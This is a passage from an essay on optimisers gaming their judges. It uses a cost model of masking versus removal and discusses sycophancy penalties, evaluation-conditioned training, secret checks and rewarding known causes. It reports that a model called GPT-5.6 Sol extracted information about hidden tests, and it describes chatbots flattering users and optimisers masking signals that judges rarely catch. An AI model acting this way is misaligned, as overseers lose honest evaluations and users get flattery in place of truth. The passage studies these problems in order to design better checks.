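In the budget model, each unit of masking takes 1 point off the signal and costs a quarter as much as a unit of removal. Suppose the judge catches half of the masking and adds a penalty of 2 points for each unit caught. Masking then gains nothing on average, so removal is the better choice. But if the optimiser finds a kind of masking that the judge catches only one time in ten, each unit of it gains 0.8 points on average, while the same money spent on removal gains 0.25.

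A heavier penalty can deter masking that the judge rarely catches, but it also does more harm when the judge mistakes removal for masking. If the penalty is 10 points and the chance of that mistake is 10%, removal gains nothing on average either, so an optimiser that can't mask safely would have no reason to remove the cost.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers a penalty of this kind for chatbots that agree with users too readily. The penalty is fairly simple to apply if developers can reliably detect agreement, and the paper cites earlier work in which it reduced sycophancy. It is less clear whether developers can apply it without losing other benefits of training on people's preferences. Because agreement is often correct, a crude penalty could also teach a chatbot to contradict users who are right.

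*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes telling the system how easily its judge can be fooled. In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. Its reward for agreeing with the user varied, and a label showed how suggestible the judge was. The researchers planned to use the trained model with a label for a stricter judge than any in training, hoping it would stop flattering. In a related experiment on bias, the method worked best under such an unseen label. But the researchers could set the judge's suggestibility exactly, whereas a developer with human raters would have to estimate how easily each one could be fooled. A wrong label could teach the system to flatter a judge labeled strict.

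Any check must also be out of the optimiser's reach. Brand's patients could switch off their warning device, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about tests that were supposed to be hidden. An independent examiner can help, but costs money and may come to depend on the firm that pays it.

Even a secret check becomes less reliable if a developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose a version that masks the signal has a 5% chance of passing the check. If the developer tries 100 such versions, with independent chances, the probability that at least one passes is 99.4%. It is safer to reserve one check for the final version, use it once, and then replace it.

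### Rewarding known causes

A judge who knows what causes the damage can reward people for acting on the cause. For example, a clinic could earn a fee for treating bladder infections with an antibiotic, whatever its patients said about their pain. This avoids the long wait for later outcomes, but the judge must first learn what causes the damage, as the proof by Miller and colleagues implies.

That knowledge may be wrong or incomplete. A judge who rewarded GLPG1972 for the 53% fall in its blood marker would have rewarded a drug that then failed its larger trial. The rewarded action can also become a proxy. A clinic that earns a fee for each antibiotic prescription has a reason to prescribe antibiotics to people with no infection, which risks side effects and encourages resistant bacteria. The judge could pay only when a laboratory finds bacteria before treatment and none afterwards, but the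 clinic shouldn't run the laboratory.
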